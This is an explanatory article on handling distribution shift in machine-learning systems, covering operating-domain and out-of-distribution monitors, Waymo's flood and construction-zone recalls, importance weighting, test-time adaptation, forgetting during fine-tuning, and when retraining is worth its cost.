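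- A model monitor examines the network's internal values or output for signs of an error. Theirs records the internal values that accompany correct detections, puts boxes around groups of them, and rejects a detection that falls outside the boxes.

By this division, most scores that researchers call OOD detectors are model monitors, including the maximum probability and the Mahalanobis distance on a network's features. Dario and colleagues prefer separate names because an odd internal value may come from an unfamiliar image or from the network processing a familiar one incorrectly.

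The first two monitors run before the network, and the model monitor runs after it. The researchers trained the network on 6,410 images from inside the operating domain and tested it on 2,212 images of other runways, some of them outside the domain. The network made a mistake on 20.2 per cent of the test images.

| Monitors | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
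|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating domain and model | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors stopped almost half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that they complement one another. But the monitors also rejected 41 per cent of all images, and the error rate among the rest fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. Only the model monitor did much better than rejecting the same number of images at random. It stopped errors on 4.0 per cent of all images, compared with 2.1 per cent for random rejection. The operating-domain monitor rejected 20.5 per cent of images and stopped errors on 4.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for random rejection.

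This is weaker evidence against operating domains than it seems, because the network was right on more than three-quarters of the images that its domain monitor rejected, so rejecting them brought little benefit. By contrast, the road-map model would be useless to nearly every pilot, so a check that rejects helicopters would almost always prevent an error. The value of a domain check depends on how badly the model does outside the domain, which the company can learn only by testing it there. The experiment's monitor also couldn't check the whole domain, because the written version required clear daylight and the images came without weather records.

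In a second experiment, the researchers added blur, fog, noise or excess brightness to the images but left the position data unchanged, so the operating-domain monitor would have detected nothing. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6 per cent of the images. The OOD monitor stopped all of these errors, while the model monitor stopped errors on only 4.7 per cent of all images.

The OOD monitor got some of its best results by rejecting everything. With medium blur from an out-of-focus lens, it stopped every error but also rejected every correct result. With medium blur like that from frosted glass, the network failed on 38.6 per cent of images and the monitor caught errors on only 6.0 per cent. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

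### What to do when a check fails

Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge the whole system by whether it can still act safely, because a robot has to do something even when a monitor flags one of its models as unreliable. A delivery drone might land or continue with reduced functions, but landing on a busy road because its sensors are impaired would create a new hazard.

They also point out that the same kind of error can matter a lot or hardly at all. A drone that fails to detect a distant bird will probably be fine, but one that fails to detect a nearby tree may crash. For the pilot at the estuary, a road route wastes 12 minutes while a straight line enters restricted airspace, so the system should take more care to avoid the straight line.

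The company has four main responses to a request that fails its check.

| Response | When it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The request is clearly outside the domain | The customer gets no route, and false alarms turn drivers away |
| Ask for the missing fact | The vehicle is blank or unclear | A delay, and no route if the answer is "helicopter" |
| Hand over to a person or another planner | Someone or something else can do the task | Staff time, or a second system to build and test |
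| Stop safely | A vehicle is already moving | The stopped vehicle may block or endanger others |

Asking customers usually takes little time. If the form takes each customer ten seconds longer, 10,000 requests would add about 28 hours in total, and saving customers' answers would remove most of that. Sending flagged requests to staff takes more time. At the usual threshold, a detection score raises about 500 false alarms in 10,000 requests, which would take staff about 42 hours to handle at five minutes each. Dispatchers who only know roads also couldn't help the pilots.

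A fallback planner also needs an operating domain. A simple flight planner that receives points A and B but not the airspace limits would return the straight line across the estuary, which is worse than a refusal. Stopping is not a meaningful fallback for an app that has not yet given a route.

Refusing can also become so frequent that the system is useless. Saeed and colleagues measure the error rate among the requests that the system answers:

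R(τ) = Pr[ŷ ≠ y | r(x) ≤ τ]

Here r(x) is an estimate of how risky it is to answer x, τ is the highest risk the system accepts, and ŷ is the model's answer. A lower τ usually means fewer errors but also fewer answers. To choose τ, the researchers start with a strict value and test it on held-back cases. If the 90 per cent upper confidence limit on the error rate is below the target, they try a looser value, and they stop at the first failure. Even with no errors, a value of τ needs at least 22 answered cases to pass for a 10 per cent target and 45 for a 5 per cent target.

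The rule was tested in nine changed settings, with three training runs in each, giving 27 tests per model. With a target error rate of 10 per cent, the smaller model answered 33 per cent of requests, and 5.2 per cent of its answers were wrong on average. The larger model answered 60 per cent, with 6.2 per cent wrong. Both averages are below the target, but the error rate exceeded 10 per cent in four of the smaller model's tests and six of the larger one's. With a target of 5 per cent, the smaller model refused every request in the changed settings.

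Saeed and colleagues state that the threshold's guarantee can't extend to unseen shifts. In two of the unfamiliar collections, 30 to 60 per cent of the smaller model's most confident decisions were wrong, even when the researchers kept only the top 5 per cent. A stricter threshold can't prevent many errors like these, but a written description of the model's operating domain might, if someone had thought to exclude those collections.

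### Waymo's floods and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides several public examples of operating limits and fallbacks. The recall reports describe what its cars did but don't establish which situations were absent from training, so the cases are evidence about whole systems, not proof of distribution shift. They are also a small part of a service that provides more than half a million trips a week, according to the company figure quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

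On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and carried on, according to Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Floodwater from a creek in San Antonio swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

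The flood detection worked but the response was inadequate, so a more sensitive detector would not have prevented this. According to the filing, the defect was that on faster roads the cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating domain on the day of the incident, using weather limits and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It could do this quickly because the cars didn't have to handle water any better. The restriction works only if the forecast and the map identify the danger before a car gets there, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report. In May the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis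 from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The limits may therefore not have been enough, although some of those streets may have been slower ones, which the recall did not cover.

A recall in December 2025 involved a similar gap between detection and response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out. A test of whether the cars could recognise a school bus might have missed this fault.

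IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that Waymo's cars stopped in traffic during widespread power cuts in San Francisco that same month, causing gridlock. One stopped car on a quiet street is a minor nuisance, but a power cut can affect many cars at once. A company that tests its fallback on one car may therefore miss the effect of the whole fleet using it together.

### Waymo's construction zones

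Waymo's construction-zone recall of June 2026 involved failures of both detection and response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six times in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones because they didn't recognise the signs. On May 18, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the report, the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

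Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its software update improved recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. It began resuming freeway trips on June 25.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back, with Waymo counting eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, all without collisions or injuries. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, with the freeway ban as the interim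 remedy.

Taking freeways out of the operating domain prevents these incidents, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that it could significantly change the routes, length and cost of rides. CBS News reports that the department will review the restriction once Waymo shows that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them correctly.

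## When retraining is necessary

Restricting a system's use is quick, but the excluded customers get no service. To serve them, a company has to change the system, and retraining is only one way to do that. Retraining fits the model's parameters to new data, starting either from scratch or from the old parameters (fine-tuning). It can work only if the new data contain the right answers, the model's input includes the facts those answers depend on, and its output can express those answers.

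### Five questions before retraining

| Question | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Must the system serve the new context at all? | Restrict its use |
| Does the input record the context? | Add a field, or supply the missing fact from another source |
| Can the output express the right answer? | Change the output and train afresh, call a tool, or replace the model |
| Do the old examples still show the right answers? | Drop or correct the wrong ones, and retrain with new examples |
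| Are there new examples with right answers? | Reweight the old examples or adapt the model in use if the old answers still hold; otherwise collect new examples |

The order of the table matters because nothing lower down can make up for a "no" higher up. For example, even with a million flight records, a model can't learn to tell pilots from drivers if its input leaves out the vehicle.

If beach trips become more common, the old journeys still show the right routes, so the company can give beach trips more weight in training without collecting new data. If the city makes a street one-way, every old journey that used it in the forbidden direction becomes a bad example. The company can drop those journeys and fine-tune on new ones, but for a single street it is probably cheaper to give the software a current list of restrictions and reject any route that breaks them. Retraining makes even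 less sense for a flooded road, because the water may well be gone before the training finishes.

New correct answers are essential when the old ones no longer hold. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) leaves out concept shift because correcting for it requires examples with correct answers from both the old and new settings. Even if the old answers still hold, new requests without answers may not be enough. Redko and colleagues list five papers that prove impossibility results for this situation, all of which assume covariate shift.

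### Reweighting the old journeys

Counting each old beach trip five times, when such trips have become five times as common, is an example of importance weighting. The method rests on an equation for the average loss in use. If ℓ(x) is the expected loss on input x, then

Σ p_use(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p_train(x) w(x) ℓ(x), where w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

The company can estimate the right-hand side from its old journeys. The equation holds because ℓ(x) is the same on both sides, which requires x to have the same right answer in training and in use.

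Suppose beach trips rise from 1 to 5 per cent of requests, and the model does worse on them than on commutes.

| Journey | Share in training | Share in use | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 99% | 95% | 0.96 | 1% |
| Beach trip | 1% | 5% | 5 | 11% |

The unweighted average error over the training mix is 1.1 per cent. The weighted average is 0.99 × 0.96 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 × 11, or 1.5 per cent, which is the error rate in use. Retraining with the same weights penalizes errors on beach trips more heavily.

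The company can find the weights without sorting its journeys by hand. Kouw and Loog describe one method, which is to train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones, as in a two-sample test. With equal numbers of each, the weight is the probability of "new" divided by the probability of "old". For a beach trip, a perfect classifier gives a probability of 5/6 for "new" and 1/6 for "old", so the weight is 5.

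Very uneven weights waste most of the data. If beach trips rise from 0.1 to 50 per cent of requests, their weight is 500. In a sample of 10,000 old journeys, ten beach trips then carry half of the total weight. A common measure of how much data is left is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which is about 40 here, so the 10,000 journeys are worth about as much as 40 equally weighted ones. Kouw and Loog warn that a classifier trained this way will concentrate on a few examples and usually generalise badly. They also point out that a weighted classifier converges only if the average squared weight over the training distribution is finite.

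Weighting may also be unnecessary. If a model can represent the right rule exactly, ordinary training will find that rule without weights, given enough data. Weights make a lasting difference only when the model is too simple to fit every journey, so that reducing errors on some journeys increases errors on others.

Retraining on reweighted data doesn't help the pilot. If requests don't state the vehicle, and pilots ask for the same pairs of places as drivers in the same proportions, every request has a weight of 1 and retraining changes nothing. If requests include a vehicle field that is always "car" in the training data, there are no helicopter requests to weight. If all the new customers are pilots, every car journey gets a weight of 0, leaving nothing to train on.

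Label shift needs weights for answers instead of inputs. Take the model that uses a blurred location trace to predict whether a driver took the motorway or the service road beside it. Suppose held-back data show that it says "service road" for 60 per cent of service-road trips and 5 per cent of motorway trips. After the roadworks begin, it says "service road" for 43.5 per cent of all trips. If s is the true share of service-road trips, then

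0.60 s + 0.05 (1 − s) = 0.435

so s is 0.70. If the share in training was 0.10, each service-road example gets a weight of 7 and each motorway example a weight of 1/3. Kouw and Loog describe the general version, black box shift estimation, which solves one such equation for each possible answer. It requires no new right answers, but the estimate becomes unstable if the model's predictions hardly depend on which road the driver took.

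### Adapting the model in use

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is working, using only the new inputs. A widely used method called Tent takes a batch of inputs, computes the model's probabilities for each one, and adjusts some of the parameters to reduce their average entropy:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Tent makes the model more confident by lowering the entropy of its predictions, which concentrates the probability on one output. It also recalculates the averages and variances in the network's normalisation layers from the new batch. A simpler method, BN-adapt, does only this recalculation.

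Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three such methods on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Tent raised accuracy from 86.9 to 90.9 per cent at the mildest level and from 56.5 to 81.4 per cent at the most severe. Averaged over all 75 combinations, Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and BN-adapt by 12.2. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from recalculating the averages and variances, and the difference between the two is too small to establish that Tent is better.

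Each method also lowered the network's accuracy in six or seven of the 75 combinations. These were mostly slight changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, in which the original network was already right at least 90 per cent of the time. A company that always left adaptation on could lose some accuracy in ordinary conditions in return for a large gain in bad ones.

Adaptation gives worse results when the shift is more than damage to a photograph. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) tested it on models that interpret electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In one test, models that had learned from sensors on the scalp had to identify stages of sleep from sensors worn in the ear. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each stage.

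Tent reduced balanced accuracy for all four models, by 0.1 to 6.4 percentage points. SHOT, which also uses gradients to change the network, reduced it for three models and left the fourth unchanged. T3A raised it for three models, by 2.2 to 4.8 points, and lowered it slightly for the fourth. T3A keeps the network's features unchanged and replaces the description of each class with the average features of the new inputs that the model assigns to that class. This may be why it is more stable, but Lee and colleagues didn't test that. T3A's gains were unreliable elsewhere, improving one model's detection of seizures by 18.9 points but giving only marginal gains on another collection of sleep recordings.

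A change of sensor is more like a change of vehicle than blur is, although changing the sensor leaves the correct sleep stages the same, while changing the vehicle changes the correct route. Tent would make matters worse for the pilot. At the junction where the model gives the inland road a probability of 0.953, the entropy is 0.19. Raising that probability to 0.99 reduces the entropy to 0.06, which is the kind of change Tent optimizes for, even though the answer is still a road. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes the general problem that adaptation can reinforce a confident but wrong prediction.

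*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) notes that most evaluations of test-time adaptation use synthetic damage and cover at most a few tens of shifts, while a system in use for years could meet hundreds or thousands. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse in accuracy over 256 successive batches, but *ADVMEM* (2025) reports severe drops for most methods when a shift comes with inputs that depend on one another over time, as successive video frames do. Successive requests from one vehicle would be similarly related. Test-time adaptation is reasonable for a noisy location signal, provided the company checks some outcomes, but it can't supply the right answer when that answer has changed.

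### What fine-tuning can erase

If the company has new examples with correct answers, fine-tuning usually takes less compute than training from scratch. But the model may get worse at its old task, which researchers call forgetting. The loss for helicopter flights doesn't penalise bad car routes, so training on flights alone can change any parameter that car routes depend on.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show an extreme case. They trained a small transformer on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding numbers modulo 1000. Each new task wiped out its accuracy on the earlier ones. The researchers then mixed in examples of the earlier tasks, and the forgetting disappeared. This technique is called replay, and the total loss becomes

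L = L_new + γ L_old

where γ sets the importance of the old examples. Marek and colleagues didn't even need to store those examples, because a copy of the model from before each new task could generate them. The routing company can simply reuse its car journeys.

A little old data can be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned language models of five sizes on 12 kinds of text and measured how much their loss on the original text rose. They fitted the formula

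rise in old loss = A D^b / ((1 + B p) N)^a + E

where D is the amount of new text, N is the number of parameters, p is the share of old text in the mixture, and the other letters are constants for each kind of text. The formula predicts more forgetting with more new text and less with a larger model. As a rule of thumb, the researchers say that 1 per cent of old text is enough to prevent forgetting.

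Their fitted constants suggest that the benefit varies a lot. Setting p to 0.01 divides the first term by about 28 for mathematics problems, which differ greatly from the original text, but only by about 2 for English Wikipedia, which is closer to it. The company shouldn't assume that 1 per cent of car journeys would be enough for a route finder. It has millions of car journeys, so it can try several proportions.

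Replay can't add capacity to a model that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on about 100 billion words and word fragments of English, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model of the same size with much less earlier training could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. The training method may also affect how much a model forgets. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates right answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for good ones. One language model with 3 billion parameters learned the new task faster with supervised fine-tuning but forgot more.

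Forgetting seems milder in ordinary practice than these experiments might suggest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after further training in almost 30 cases, chosen to reflect common practice. It found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses in some subjects, such as culture. Developers of widely used models have good reasons to prevent forgetting, so these results don't show that a company can safely fine-tune on flights alone.

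Harmon and colleagues also argue that average accuracy can hide forgetting, so they compare answers question by question. A route finder might get 9,900 of 10,000 car journeys right both before and after fine-tuning, but fail on 80 that it used to get right and succeed on 80 that it used to get wrong. If the 80 newly failed journeys all cross the same bridge, the customers who use that bridge will notice that the route finder has become worse.

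### Applying the questions to the helicopter

Suppose the company decides to serve pilots. Training on more car journeys can't help, because they include no flights and leave the weight on the vehicle field untrained. Fine-tuning the existing model on flights would also fail while its output is limited to road segments, since even the best road route wastes 12 minutes. The company would have to change nearly every part of the system.

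| Part | Road-map model | What helicopter routes need |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle input | Missing, or always "car" | Both vehicles, in training as well as in use |
| Other inputs | Start and destination | Also airspace limits, obstacles, weather and fuel |
| Output | Road segments | Flight legs with altitudes |
| Examples | Car journeys | Permitted flights, including diversions |
| Measure of error | Minutes wasted | Minutes wasted, with a separate check for forbidden airspace |

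The flights should include diversions for the same reason that random walks helped the taxi model in Manhattan. A model trained only on direct flights may have no useful example when a pilot has to turn back. The data also needs enough cases where both vehicles travel between the same start and destination for the model to learn how the vehicle changes the route. If all the flights in the data start from heliports and all the drives start from houses, the model could use the type of building to choose between air and road, then fail when a pilot takes off from a field.

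A model trained on all this could work, but a separate flight planner may be better. A planner can store the permitted flight legs and their lengths as a network and find the shortest path with an ordinary search algorithm, which needs no training examples. At the estuary, it would join the leg from A to W to the leg from W to B and return the 20 km route. When the airspace changes, the company edits the network, while a model that had learned the old limits from past flights would need retraining or some additional check. This is a considerable advantage because the FAA updates its helicopter charts often.

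Keeping the two planners separate also leaves the road-map model's parameters unchanged, so its routes for drivers can't get worse through forgetting. The company then has to maintain two systems, and a mistake in the vehicle field sends the request to the wrong planner. Learning could still be useful within the flight planner, for example to predict how wind affects flying time, while the search algorithm enforces the hard limits on airspace.

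### Testing both vehicles before release

Whichever design the company chooses, it should test the whole system separately for each vehicle, since a combined average can hide poor results for pilots. The company can set a minimum standard for each vehicle before it sees the results and release the system only if it meets both.

For cars, the company should run the old and new systems on the same held-back journeys and list every journey that the new system routes worse, as Harmon and colleagues do with questions. For helicopters, it should hold back whole regions, because flights on a charted route resemble one another. A random split would put near copies of the training flights in the test set, so the test would show little about how the system performs in new places.

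Some tests should change only one thing. A request to go from A to B by car must return the bridge, and the same request by helicopter must return the flight through W. If the vehicle is blank, the system should prompt the user for it. The company should also move the restricted airspace in some test cases and check that the route moves with it, because otherwise the system could pass by memorising W.

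Good test results are only weak evidence that a rare, serious failure won't happen. If 300 independent test flights produce no route through forbidden airspace, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 flights without a failure. It is more practical to check every route against the airspace map before the pilot receives it, and to test that check thoroughly.

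Detection scores that use the model's features or outputs also need new thresholds, since retraining can change both. The company should add "helicopter" to the permitted vehicles in its operating domain only after these tests. It should also keep the old system ready in case the new one fails in use.

### When gradual change justifies retraining

New streets and closures pose a simpler problem than helicopters. The inputs and outputs are still suitable and new journeys keep arriving, so the company knows that retraining would help and only has to decide when it is worth the cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, turn this into a choice between two costs:

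total cost = eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods)

Here N is the number of predictions in each period, e is the cost of one error, and c is the cost of one retraining, including computing, data preparation, and the staff time to test and release the new model. The ratio α = c / (eN) is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of a period in which every prediction is wrong.

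Regol and colleagues derive a limit on the number of retrainings in the cheapest plan, r*, over T periods:

r* ≤ T − √(α / L)

L is the largest change in error, in any period, from using a model trained one period later. Adding one retraining to a plan with r retrainings replaces an older model for some of the remaining periods. This saves at most the number of those periods, times the number of periods by which the new model is newer, times L. Neither number can exceed T − r, so the saving is at most L(T − r)². If that is less than α, another retraining isn't worthwhile. In particular, if the formula gives a value below 1, the company needn't retrain at all.

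To choose a date, Regol and colleagues forecast the errors of the current model and of models that don't exist yet. Their Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF) works as follows:

1. Train models on past periods and measure each one's error in later periods.
2. Fit a simple linear regression that predicts the error from when a model was trained, when it is in use, its age, and how much the average inputs have recently changed.
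3. Turn each prediction into a range of possible errors with a probability distribution.
4. Estimate the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, and compare the two costs at their 95th percentiles.
5. Retrain if that cost is lower, then add the latest measurements and repeat in the next period.

Using the 95th percentile makes the method cautious about uncertain forecasts. The main experiments typically started with only 21 measurements from past periods, so the regression has to be simple.

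The researchers tested UPF on seven datasets, two of them synthetic. The table gives the area under the curve of total cost as α varies, so lower is better. The shift detectors retrain whenever they detect a change. CARA is an earlier method that accounts for the cost of retraining. The columns for the shift detectors and CARA show the best version for each dataset, which favours them over UPF. The last column shows the plan with the lowest possible cost, chosen with perfect knowledge of future errors.

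| Dataset | Best shift detector | Best CARA | UPF | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 2.810 | 2.715 | 2.578 | 2.422 |
| Gauss (synthetic) | 0.389 | 0.384 | 0.383 | 0.372 |
| Circles (synthetic) | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| Flight delays | 2.635 | 2.275 | 2.287 | 2.230 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.1298 | 0.1294 | 0.1293 | 0.1275 |
| Game reviews | 0.322 | 0.320 | 0.319 | 0.317 |
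| Wildlife photographs | 3.737 | 3.753 | 3.050 | 2.497 |

UPF had the lowest cost on six datasets, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays. UPF's gain on wildlife photographs was large but came from only three trials. Its gain on Yelp reviews was too small to matter much in practice. The circles data involve concept shift, because the boundary between the two classes moves a little in each period. UPF can follow such a change because it receives the right answers for past periods.

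The electricity results show why a shift detector alone is a poor guide to when to retrain. The detector ADWIN, at its stricter setting, retrained once on average whether the retraining cost α was 0.1 or 0.9, because it cannot take the cost into account. The best plan with perfect knowledge retrained 5.6 times on average at the lower cost and never at the higher one. UPF retrained 2.5 and 0.1 times, respectively, so it retrained less when the cost was higher, but still too seldom at the lower cost.

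A company can rarely calculate α exactly. In a test on the game reviews, UPF's total cost rose by more than 1 per cent only when the estimate of α was far from the true value, and overestimates did more harm than underestimates.

### A calculation over 12 months

Suppose a road-map model has an error rate of 0.05 when new, and the rate rises by 0.02 with each month of age. The model is one month old in the first month of the plan. If the company retrains it, its age resets to zero that month.

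If the company never retrains, the model's age runs from 1 to 12 months, and the monthly error rates add up to

12 × 0.05 + 0.02 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 2.16

If the company retrains once, in month 6, the model's age runs from 1 to 5 and then from 0 to 6. The sum is 12 × 0.05 + 0.02 × (15 + 21) = 1.32. Retraining reduces the sum by 0.84, so it is worthwhile if α is below 0.84. The same method gives the value of further retrainings.

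| Retrainings | Months | Sum of monthly error rates | Saving from the last one added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.16 | – |
| 1 | 6 | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 5 and 9 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 4, 7 and 10 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

Say the company answers 10,000 requests a month, each wrong route costs it £2, and retraining costs £10,000. Then eN is £20,000 and α is 0.5, so the company should retrain once. The total cost is £43,200 if it never retrains, £36,400 if it retrains once and £40,800 if it retrains twice.

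The formula for r* is much less precise. L is 0.02 here, so when α is 0.5 the limit is 12 − √25, or 7 retrainings, but the best number is 1. The formula rules out retraining only if α is above 2.42, while the full calculation rules it out above 0.84. The limit can also be slightly too low when α is very small. If α is 0.01, the limit is 11.3, but the best number is 12, which means retraining every month.

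The result also assumes that each retraining brings the error back to 0.05. In the supply-chain study, quarterly retraining during COVID-19 recovered only part of the lost coverage. If the retrained model started at 0.15, the sum with one retraining in month 6 would be 2.02. The saving would be only 0.14, and at £10,000 the retraining would no longer be worth it.

### Sudden changes and dangerous failures

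This calculation doesn't apply when pilots start sending requests. UPF forecasts future errors from past ones, and a year of car journeys contains no pattern that would predict errors on helicopter routes. An estimate of L from the same year would also be far too small if the error on some requests jumped from 5 to 100 per cent overnight. Even with a perfect forecast, the calculation would only compare keeping the model with retraining it. If the input has no vehicle field and the output has no flight legs, retraining wouldn't reduce the pilots' error, so under the formula it would be cheaper to keep the model.

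The formula also uses a single value of e, the cost of an error, but a route through restricted airspace is worse than one that wastes 12 minutes. The company could give the airspace error a very high cost, which would make α tiny and result in monthly retraining. But pilots who fly before the next retraining would still receive the dangerous route. If a failure could kill someone, the company should stop handling the affected requests at once, whatever retraining costs, and resume only after the repaired system has passed its tests.
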